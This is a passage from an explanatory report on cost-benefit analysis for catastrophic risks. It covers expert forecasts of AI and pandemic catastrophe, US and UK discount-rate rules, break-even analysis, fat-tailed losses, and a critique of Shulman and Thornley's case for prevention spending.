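The agreement between the totals is mostly luck. Lost GDP was less than a third of the forecast because the economy recovered much faster than CBO had expected. About twice as many people died as Cutler and Summers had forecast, but the institute valued deaths by the years of healthy life lost, which gives a lower value per death when most victims are old.

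Congress set aside $4.6 trillion for relief, but most of it went to households and firms as cash. A cash transfer isn't a cost to society, because it makes one person richer and a future taxpayer poorer by the same amount. So the institute counted only the $0.5 trillion of goods and services that the government bought, plus $0.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion for the economic activity that the extra taxes will discourage.

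The analyst has to estimate N and Y separately for each scenario. The value of the deaths rises roughly in proportion to their number, at least while each person's risk stays small, but lost output may not. It would therefore be a mistake to price an engineered pandemic by multiplying the $16 trillion by its death toll relative to Covid-19. The 1918 influenza killed about twice as large a share of Americans as Covid-19 but, according to Martin and Pindyck, had little effect on GDP, while Covid-19 closed much of the economy. If a pathogen killed 5% of the population today, people would probably stay at home, and the power stations and food supply might then fail for lack of staff.

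## From the price of a catastrophe to the benefit of a policy

The $16 trillion that Cutler and Summers calculated is the price of a pandemic that had already begun. To turn a price like that into the benefit of a policy, an analyst needs three more numbers: the baseline probability p, which is the chance of the event without the policy; the share f of that chance which the policy removes; and the discount rate r. The reduction in probability, Δp, is p × f, so the earlier formula becomes:

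**B = p × f × (N × V + Y) ÷ (1 + r)^t**

In the first worked example, p was 2% over ten years and f was a quarter. If either is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the benefit, however carefully the analyst has valued the deaths.

### How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers estimate p by asking people. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a 2022 tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025) reports forecasts about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose.

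To compare a risk P over T years with a yearly one, the analyst can spread it evenly:

**yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)**

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Yearly, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 1 in 3,600 |
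| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% | 1 in 610 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 1 in 1,950 |
| Biology and biosecurity experts, 2025 | A human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000, if AI matches top virologists at laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% a year | 1 in 67 |

The answers differ partly because they respond to different questions. Disempowerment might kill nobody, so an analyst who multiplied the researchers' 5% by 8 billion deaths would be valuing an event that many of them didn't have in mind. Some well-known figures are even vaguer. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He gave no death toll or date, so the formula can't use his figure.

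The median can also mislead. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%, and an analyst who gives each expert equal weight should use the mean to calculate expected deaths. In the 2023 survey the mean was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, so using it would raise the estimated benefit of every policy by the same factor, mostly because of the answers from the most worried respondents.

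Some of the tournament's short-run forecasts can already be checked, unlike those for 2100. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, but this is only weak evidence about whether capable systems will kill people. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

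The cost of the policy determines whether the disagreement matters. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills 10% of humanity, including 34 million Americans whose lives are valued at $13 million each. The rule would be worth about $12 billion a year to Americans on the superforecasters' estimate and $72 billion on the experts'. It would be worth adopting on either estimate if it cost $1 billion a year, but only on the experts' if it cost $20 billion. Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, use their own assumed risks.

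### How much of the risk a policy removes

The share of the danger that a policy removes, f, is usually the weakest input, because a policy can look strict and still leave most of the danger in place. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of attempts to get help with a pathogen from one company's models. If half of all attackers already use another developer's equally good model, f is 45%. If the blocked attackers then switch to that model too, f is close to zero.

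Unusually, Williams and colleagues asked experts about this directly. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% without the AI capability and 1.5% with it. If governments required screening of synthetic DNA orders and developers put strong safeguards on their models, the estimate fell to 0.4%, a cut of 1.1 percentage points, or nearly three quarters.

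At $13 million per death and only 100,000 deaths, the 1.1-point cut in risk is worth $14.3 billion a year. If 4% of the dead were American and the analyst counted only those deaths, it would be worth $570 million a year. Both figures cover DNA screening and the safeguards together. If screening alone would remove most of the risk, the safeguards would add little, and an agency that credited each measure with the full 1.1 points would count the same lives twice.

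These answers are opinions from people whose work is to prevent epidemics, and nobody has tried the measures at scale. They are probably still better than an official's guess.

### American discount rates

OMB's Circular A-4 sets out how US agencies should analyse regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7% a year. The lower rate is roughly the past after-inflation return on long-term government bonds, and the higher is the average pre-tax return on private capital. The Biden administration's 2023 version dropped the 7% rate and used 2% for the years to 2079, falling to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172, according to the National Law Review.

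The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is back in force. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the January 2025 order in which President Trump told OMB to reinstate it. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. HHS's standard values for 2026 still use discount rates of 3% and 7%.

A separate circular, A-94, covers federal spending programmes. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) brought back the 1992 version, whose base rate is 7%.

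The next table shows how different discount rates affect the value of a $1 billion benefit and of the earlier policy, which costs $8 billion today and brings an undiscounted benefit of $15 billion in ten years.

| Discount rate | $1 billion in 10 years | $1 billion in 50 years | Benefit of the earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $862 million | $475 million | $12.9 billion |
| 2% | $820 million | $372 million | $12.3 billion |
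| 3% | $744 million | $228 million | $11.2 billion |
| 7% | $508 million | $34 million | $7.6 billion |

The policy passes the cost-benefit test at every discount rate except 7%. A biosecurity measure could therefore look worthwhile as a regulation, because the agency also reports the result at 3%, but fail as a spending programme.

The failure depends on the cautious assumption that the whole benefit arrives in year ten. If the policy lowers the risk by the same amount in each of the ten years, the benefit at 7% is $10.5 billion and the policy passes. This timing is easy to get wrong for AI because some measures reduce risk as soon as developers adopt them, while others, such as research, may take years.

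### British discount rates

The UK Treasury's Green Book used 3.5% for the first 30 years until 2026. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* builds the rate up from the "Ramsey rule":

**r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%**

Here δ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and μ is the curvature of the utility function, which Martin and Pindyck call η. L is an allowance for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk. HM Treasury says a high L implies that society should consume more in the near term, given the risk of serious shocks.

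Including an allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate is awkward when the policy's purpose is to prevent one. An allowance of 1% a year cuts the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 39%, because a catastrophe may happen before the benefit arrives. An analyst who applies it to an AI safety rule lowers the rule's estimated value because of a danger the rule is meant to reduce.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, recommend a different treatment. They note that L mixes existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They keep the 1% but justify it as a premium for the fact that most public projects pay off best in good times. Rare disasters get a term of their own, and it lowers the rate, because a pound saved is worth more if the future may turn out much poorer:

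0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines, they settle on 2% before risk and 3% for ordinary projects.

They also propose a 1.5% rate for "social insurance", meaning projects that protect society against severe shocks and bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing worst. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a comment from the British actuaries' professional body, adds flood defences and the resilience of critical infrastructure.

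Protecting against an engineered pandemic and hardening the grid against an AI cyberattack both fit this description well. The argument is weaker for dangers that come with an AI boom. If the catastrophe is most likely after AI has made people several times richer, the survivors might still be better off than people are today, so a pound saved for them would be worth less.

The Treasury announced the cut to 3% in September 2026 (Parashuraman, Reuters), and the Chancellor confirmed it in the Budget (University of York, 2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, so an analyst should check the Treasury's formal response before using the 1.5% rate.

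### Discounting lives

Because the VSL grows with incomes, discounting a death at 3% lowers its value by less than 3% a year. With HHS's growth rate of 1.117%, the effective discount rate on deaths is about 1.9%. The Green Book has had a separate 1.5% rate for health, which leaves out the term for growing wealth. Freeman and Groom would drop this rate, put a money value on health, raise that value by about 2% a year, and discount it like everything else. Under the old 3.5% rate, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

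The growth forecast therefore enters the calculation twice, and Freeman and Groom found that some departments were using one growth figure for benefits and another for the discount rate. Rapid growth from AI would make this mistake very serious. If consumption grew by 10% a year, δ + μg alone would be 13% with their value of μ. A death avoided in ten years would then count for 29% as much as one avoided today if the VSL stayed flat, or 76% if the VSL rose in line with incomes.

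### What the rules require when the risk is uncertain

The 2003 Circular A-4 calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty, with probability distributions, when a rule's yearly effects are $1 billion or more. For smaller rules, agencies can vary the main inputs and show how the answer changes. When an important benefit has not been given a money value, the circular recommends a threshold or "break-even" analysis.

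British guidance gives officials more room for judgment. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), the new Green Book says that no single summary figure is enough to decide whether a proposal is value for money. Officials can approve a proposal whose costs exceed its measured benefits if it also has large benefits that haven't been given a money value. The earlier policy has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4 if deaths are given a money value and about 0.5 if they aren't. A British official could still approve it at 0.5, but would need to explain why.

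HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) also says that the effort put into an appraisal should match the proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk. For the largest projects, Freeman and Groom want analysts to model the effects on welfare directly instead of relying on a standard discount rate. They would handle irreversible losses, such as extinction or lock-in, with "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open until more is known.

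They also want to end the testing of different discount rates, because they think the Treasury should have one best view. That is sensible for hospitals and roads, but an American-style table with two rates is more informative for an AI policy whose benefits may arrive in five years or in fifty.

### Break-even analysis

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to justify expensive rules without knowing how likely another attack was or how much a rule would reduce that chance. Its agencies often reported how effective a rule would have to be for its benefits to equal its cost.

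*Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Willis and LaTourrette, 2008) applies the method to a rule that required travellers entering by land from Canada and Mexico to carry passports or similar documents. A commercial model of terrorism risk, combined with a range of values for casualties, gave expected losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would break even if it reduced those losses by 7% to 13%. If the true risk were half as large, the rule would have to reduce losses by 14% to 26%.

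For a catastrophe of known size, the calculation is simpler:

**break-even cut in yearly risk = yearly cost ÷ price of the event**

Suppose an AI rule costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent an event that would kill one million people. At $13 million per death, the loss would be $13 trillion. The rule would break even if it reduced the annual probability of the event by 1 in 13,000 ($1 billion divided by $13 trillion), or 0.0077 percentage points. Adding $5 trillion of lost output would lower this threshold to 1 in 18,000.

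The discount rate doesn't matter here because each year's spending reduces the risk in the same year. If the reduction came ten years after the spending, the rule would have to cut the risk by 1 in 9,700 at a 3% rate, or 1 in 6,600 at 7%.

A cut of 1 in 13,000 sounds tiny, but whether a rule can achieve it depends on the baseline:

| Yearly risk without the rule | Share the rule must remove |
|---|---|
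| 1 in 100 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77% |
| 1 in 20,000 | More than all of it |

So break-even analysis replaces the question of what a rule is worth with the question of how much it reduces risk, which somebody still has to answer. An official who thinks the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 might readily believe that a rule removes 8% of it. One who thinks the risk is 1 in 20,000 should reject the rule, and the break-even figure gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

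The method also does not compare policies. Two rules might each need to cut the risk by at least 1 in 13,000 to pass. If one would cut it by 1 in 12,000 and the other by 1 in 500, both pass, but the second is worth 24 times as much.

Agencies can also use the same risk to justify several rules. If the baseline risk is 1 in 2,600, five rules costing $1 billion each would together have to remove all of it to break even. The reduction required of each rule would look modest in its own impact analysis, since it is only a fifth of the risk.

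The break-even threshold is least useful for the largest events. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and each death is valued at $13 million, a rule that costs $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by about 1 in 100 million. Almost any rule might do that, and nobody could tell whether it had. A rule might also raise the risk by as much, for example by driving development to a country with weaker safeguards. The analyst then has to argue from how the rule would work, because the threshold doesn't show whether the rule is worth adopting.

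### When the expected loss has no limit

All these calculations assume that expected losses add up to a finite number. The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) describes conditions in which they don't. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

Under the standard utility function with η at 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. The amount society would pay today for a guaranteed future dollar depends on that dollar's value in each possible outcome, multiplied by the outcome's probability. In the next table, consumption has a 1% chance of halving once. Each further halving is a third as likely as the one before in the fat-tailed case, and a tenth as likely in the thinner-tailed case.

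| Times consumption halves | Value of an extra dollar | Value × probability, fat tail | Value × probability, thinner tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.071 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.53 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 9.5 | Almost zero |

The thinner-tailed column adds up to 0.067 however far it continues. The total of the fat-tailed column grows without limit, because the value of a dollar quadruples at each step while the probability falls only to a third of what it was. In that case, society would give up almost everything it has today for a little more security in the worst outcomes.

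Weitzman argued that fat tails follow from ignorance. Even if growth follows a normal distribution, where outcomes quickly become rarer as they get more extreme, people have to estimate its spread from a limited number of past observations. Allowing for the chance that this estimate is too low gives a distribution with a much fatter tail. There is even less data on AI than on the climate, so the argument applies to AI at least as strongly.

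He didn't think society should spend everything. He put a floor under consumption, based on something like a VSL for civilisation, which makes the answer finite. But the answer depends heavily on where the floor is, which we can't determine from the data.

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if the second condition were true. If they did, they would spend nearly all their income on reducing any tiny chance of extinction, including from an asteroid strike. He also pointed out that governments can learn and change course before the worst climate outcomes arrive. They would have less time to do so with an engineered pathogen, which could spread around the world in weeks.

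Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also thinks that the value of an extra dollar must have a limit. Suppose it stops rising once consumption falls to an eighth of its normal level, which Martin and Pindyck's formula treats as equivalent to death when η is 2. The fat-tailed column then adds up to 0.20 and the thinner-tailed one to 0.063. The fat-tailed total is still about three times the other, but both are finite. Pindyck shows that, with such a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if it makes moderately large losses more likely. He adds that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't give up nearly everything to avert each one.

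Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, is more sympathetic to Weitzman. He finds that economists could extend the theorem to answer most of the objections, including the objections to fat tails. The objection to the utility function remains, but anyone who makes it has to say how bad a catastrophe is, a question Millner thinks economists have neglected. He shows that some reasonable-looking ways of combining people's preferences make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when no individual considers it infinitely bad. He also argues that the usual welfare functions are poorly suited to evaluating events that change the size of the population, which would include most of the AI catastrophes in this literature.

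The formula with N × V can't produce an infinite loss, because at most about 8 billion people can die. But a milder version of the problem remains. Suppose an analyst considers three events:

| Deaths | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 |

Four fifths of the expected deaths come from the event whose probability she knows least about. If the true probability of that event is 1 in 100 million, the total falls from 10,000 to about 2,100. She should therefore report the total with and without that event, because if a policy passes the cost-benefit test without it, the argument about tails doesn't affect the decision.

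### What official assessments of AI rules have done

The best-known official assessments of AI rules have estimated the cost of compliance but left out catastrophes. The European Commission's 2021 assessment for the EU's AI Act estimated that the requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000. Checking that the system complied could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights mostly in words. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" during negotiations, so the assessment didn't cover them.

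In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs and safety tests. It estimated that the reporting would take about 5,000 hours of work a year and gave no dollar value for the national-security benefit.

California's privacy regulator went further the same year, when it assessed proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. It estimated that the rules would reduce losses from cybercrime by $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. Cybercrime causes ordinary losses every year, which is why the regulator had data on them.

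A break-even calculation would have been possible in each case, and it needs no estimate of the baseline. Suppose a state law on frontier models costs developers $50 million a year. It would break even if it cut the yearly risk of an event that kills a million people by 1 in 260,000. For an event that kills 51 people, just above the threshold in California's SB 53, the cut would have to be 7.5 percentage points. Such a law would therefore be hard to justify by the smallest events its definition covers, and an assessor would need to state the size of the larger events she had in mind.

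## Shulman and Thornley's case from the interests of living people

The American judge Richard Posner tried to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in his book *Catastrophe*, long before governments assessed AI rules. According to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, his rule of thumb is that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability.

Posner mostly applied this rule in reverse, dividing current spending by the loss to find the yearly probability at which that spending would be right. In a talk covered by Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he valued the loss from a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. This included $700 trillion for the deaths, at $7 million each, and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on biodefence research, which would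 be right if the yearly chance of the attack were 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real chance was much higher, and therefore that the country was spending too little.

Reason objected that Posner had ignored intelligence work, the military and ordinary medical research, and guessed that all this spending implied a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That guess is too high, because at Posner's valuation a probability of 1 in 1,000 would imply spending $1 trillion a year, about twice the American defence budget at the time.

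Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, makes a better objection. Posner compares total spending with the total expected loss, but the decision depends on what the next dollar achieves. Suppose spending E lowers the probability of a loss L according to P = kE^(−a), where a measures how well the money works. The best level of spending is then:

**E = a × P × L**

Posner's rule is right only if a is 1. If no available measure can reduce the risk, then a and the right amount to spend are both zero, however bad the disaster.

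Posner also cut the value of a life a hundredfold for any event with a yearly probability below one in a million. He therefore put the loss from an asteroid that kills all 6 billion people at $600 trillion, even after doubling the deaths to allow for future lives. He put the loss from a smaller, more likely asteroid that kills 1.5 billion at $3 quadrillion, five times as much. Parson finds none of the arguments for this cut "remotely persuasive", which seems right.

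Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, also used asteroids as his example, but he valued prevention mainly by the future lives that extinction would rule out. He also calculated that, even if those lives were left out and humanity had only one more generation to live, ordinary values for a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, as RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports. The United States was spending $4 million on it.

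Parson puts expected deaths from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 a year, so Matheny's range is reasonable for a VSL of a few million dollars. But that range is the value of removing the whole risk, and a telescope removes only part of it.

### Why future generations stay out

RealClearScience also describes a calculation that counts future people. It values 3 quadrillion future humans at $50,000 each, for a total of $150 quintillion. By this calculation, it would make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, which is more than nine times what the world produces in a year.

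Shulman and Thornley want to avoid conclusions like this one. They write partly for longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, and advise them not to base government policy on the value of future generations. Many citizens don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. Anyone who does accept this may have to demand huge sacrifices from living people for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. A government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or keep colonies of people sealed off underground and trained to rebuild civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and voters would soon remove the government.

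They also object to combining the two approaches, and give Matheny as an example. An analyst who counts future lives when she values a policy shouldn't then compare its cost per life with a threshold that governments set for ordinary health spending. The threshold wasn't meant for a benefit that large, and a government that funded every policy that passed this test would spend far more than its citizens want.

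Shulman and Thornley therefore count only American deaths in the catastrophe itself. An earlier online essay, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a rougher estimate that also left out people not yet born. It multiplied 7.6 billion living people by an average of 32.5 remaining years to get 247 billion years of life lost if humanity went extinct.

### The calculation

The risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimates that over the next century, the risk of an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential, is 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and that the risk of full-scale nuclear war is 5%. Shulman and Thornley treat all three as global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, and assume that the risks are independent.

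| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over a century | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 17% |
| Risk over a decade | 1 − 0.83^(1/10) | 1.85% |
| Each American's risk of dying in one this decade | 1.85% × 5/9, less a little for people who die of something else | about 1% |
| American lives saved by a cut of 0.1 percentage points | 0.00055 × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
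| Discounted for ten years at 7% | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

The factor of 5/9 appears because the event would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. Cutting the risk of the event by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each person's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley compare the $646 billion benefit with the cost of a ten-year programme, which they expect to be less than $400 billion. Per American, the benefit is worth nearly $2,000 and the cost is less than about $1,200. Each person's risk changes little enough for the VSL to be a fair guide.

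Several inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is roughly the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate in use. The calculation also assumes that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the whole reduction in risk comes at the end. Some of the life-years saved would go to people born during the decade, but about 80% would go to Americans already alive.

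| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious case, counting only people already alive | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Cautious case | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Cautious case, but with a cut of 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| Cut of 0.5 points, VSL of $11.8 million, discount rate of 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1. The benefit in the last row is about 12 times the benefit in the cautious case. The larger cut, which is their own judgment, multiplies the benefit by five, while the official VSL and discount rate multiply it by only about two and a half.

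### AI on its own

Most of the programme's spending is on protection against disease. The itemised costs total $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. The largest item, $176.4 billion, is ten years of the biosecurity spending in President Biden's 2023 budget. Another $122.4 billion would build and run a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention would cost $0.8 billion. They also allow up to $10 billion for nuclear risk and up to $10 billion for research on making powerful AI systems do what people intend, understanding how they work and governing them.

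AI therefore makes up more than half of the assumed risk and about 3% of the cost. Shulman and Thornley don't calculate a break-even point for each hazard, but their cautious inputs can be used to do so. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.00155 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000.

| Hazard | Ten-year cost | Assumed risk this decade | Break-even cut in risk | Share of the risk it must remove |
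|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | $299.6 billion | 0.30% | 1 in 2,200 | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 1 in 65,000 | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 1.05% | 1 in 65,000 | 0.15% |

The $10 billion of AI spending would pass a cost-benefit test even on much lower estimates of the danger. If an event kills everyone, the share of people killed rises from 5/9 to 1, and the spending needs to lower the event's probability by only about 1 in 117,000 to break even. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI causes extinction at about 1 in 2,000 per decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove only about 2% of that risk.

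It doesn't follow that every $10 billion labelled "AI safety" is well spent, because some research meant to make models safer also makes them more useful, which could bring dangerous systems sooner.

The pandemic measures are much harder to justify this way, because they would have to remove 15% of the risk, which is a large reduction. But they would cost about $30 billion a year, slightly less than the $32 billion that Shulman and Thornley would pay to make another Covid-19 less likely by 0.2 percentage points a year. So most of the programme's cost can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event, although only by a thin margin.

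### How good are the risk figures?

The dollar benefit depends on the cut of 0.1 percentage points, and the 17% doesn't enter the calculation. The starting risk matters only because it affects how believable that cut is. The programme has to remove about a twentieth of the risk if the figure for the decade is 1.85%, but more than half if the true figure is ten times lower.

Ord's figure for AI doesn't quite fit the definition of a global catastrophe, because it includes outcomes, such as permanent disempowerment, that might not kill 5 billion people. If only half of the AI risk involved deaths on that scale, the figure for the century would fall from 17% to about 12.5%. On the other hand, Ord's 3% for pandemics excludes any that kill billions but let humanity recover, and Shulman and Thornley think such pandemics are fairly likely.

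The nuclear figure is also open to dispute. It assumes that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities cooled the planet. Some scientists doubt that the cooling would be so severe. Shulman also thinks cooling that severe is less likely than the estimate he and Thornley cite suggests, though he still expects such a war to kill billions. They put the chance of a full-scale war this century at around 3%, not 5%.

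Dividing the century's risk evenly between decades is another simplification. The most dangerous period for AI might be more than ten years away, in which case the risk this decade is lower. Shulman and Thornley answer that the world will probably be better prepared later. Recent progress in AI makes it harder to assume that the danger will come late, which is a reason to doubt the even split but not evidence for any particular number.

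### The assumed cut

The argument depends on the programme's 0.1-percentage-point reduction in catastrophe risk, which Shulman and Thornley support with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ only in what we are unsure about. If the evidence suggests a 55% chance that a Democrat wins the next presidential election, a Democrat wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this "a low bar".

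The thought experiment helps readers understand what a 0.1-point cut in risk means, but it gives them no new reason to believe the programme would achieve it. Readers who were unsure whether the programme would lower the risk by that much will be just as unsure how many of the worlds it would work in. Evidence about the programme's parts would help more, such as how early wastewater monitoring detects a new virus or how often safety tests catch a dangerous model.

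In the cautious case, the programme must reduce the risk by 0.062 percentage points to break even. The conclusion is rather fragile here, because the programme's costs exceed its benefits if it works only 60% as well as assumed. With the department's main VSL and a 3% discount rate, the conclusion is fairly robust, because the programme breaks even at 0.025 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,000.

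### Equal risk and a single package

Shulman and Thornley assume that an American is as likely as anyone else to die in a global catastrophe. This is plausible for an AI takeover, which would be unlikely to spare any one country, but less so for nuclear war and pandemics. Americans would be among the first to die in a war with Russia, but they would be relatively safe in a famine that followed a war between other countries, because the United States exports food. Better hospitals might also protect them in a pandemic. If Americans faced half the average risk, the benefit in the cautious case would be $323 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test.

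Combining three hazards in one package also hides which parts are worth funding. Suppose the most effective $100 billion of the programme cut the risk by 0.07 percentage points and the other $300 billion cut it by 0.03. The first part would be worth $452 billion and the second only $194 billion. The whole package would pass a cost-benefit test, with $646 billion of benefits for $400 billion, but the government should fund only the first part, because the second would cost more than it is worth.

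The measures in Shulman and Thornley's package can also reduce each other's benefits. In one of their examples, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more. Shulman and Thornley use this to argue that longtermists would gain little by spending beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports, but the same diminishing returns apply to the measures within their own package.

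### Cheaper ways to save lives

Someone could accept all the numbers and still object that, if only living people matter, a donor might do better to fund malaria nets than to prevent catastrophes. In the cautious case, the programme costs $400 billion and saves about 5 million lives worldwide, or $80,000 per life. The most effective health charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000. To match them, the $10 billion for AI would have to save 2 million expected lives. That would require cutting the risk by 1 in 2,500, which is 26 times the break-even cut.

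Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of each policy with what people would pay for it, and a government should adopt every policy that passes, not just the one that ranks highest. Shulman and Thornley accordingly define the policy they want as funding all the measures against catastrophe that pass the test. If a malaria programme has a much higher ratio of benefits to costs than a safety programme, the government should still fund both, provided the safety programme is also worth its cost.

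This works for a government that can raise taxes or borrow, but not for a charity or an agency with a fixed budget, because a dollar spent on one thing is a dollar less for the other. The objection also changes whose lives count, since the people who can be saved for $5,000 each nearly all live abroad, while Shulman and Thornley count only Americans. On that basis, their programme costs $2.2 million per life saved, which they say is less than many American transport and environmental rules cost.

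Health economists often use a lower standard than the VSL. One common American threshold is $50,000 for a year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley reply that this figure dates from the mid-1990s and would be over $100,000 if updated for inflation and growth. At $100,000, the cautious estimate of the programme's benefit is $412 billion, so the programme only just passes. It would fail at $50,000, where the benefit would be $206 billion. Shulman and Thornley believe many of the separate measures would still pass, which is probably true of the AI work because it costs so little.

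### Ord's disagreement

Ord disagreed with parts of the argument when Shulman and Thornley posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023. He thought that concern for living people might well justify a lot of government spending, but that their numbers fell slightly short of showing it. Even in the United States, the package only narrowly passed the cost-benefit test, and it relied on guesses about risk reduction of a kind that officials usually dislike. He also saw a problem with evaluating the spending as a single package, because if the average dollar barely passes, many individual dollars must fail.

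Ord's other main point was that the case doesn't apply to smaller or poorer countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and Ord took its official value of a life, around £2 million, to be about a fifth of the American one. He concluded that the package would fail there by a factor of about 25. That overstates the gap, because the cautious case uses $7 million per life and starts with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6. With £2 million worth about $2.7 million, the benefit to Britain would be about $52 billion. The package would still fail by a factor of about eight, so Ord is right that Britain should not buy it alone.

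The authors replied that the narrow pass came from their cautious assumptions, and that with more reasonable ones each measure would plausibly pass by itself. They later added the estimate of 0.5 points to the paper. They defended the guesswork by saying that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But such estimates may be biased upward, because people who write about catastrophes tend to be those who think them likely, and an official choosing among many proposals will tend to pick those whose benefits someone has overestimated.

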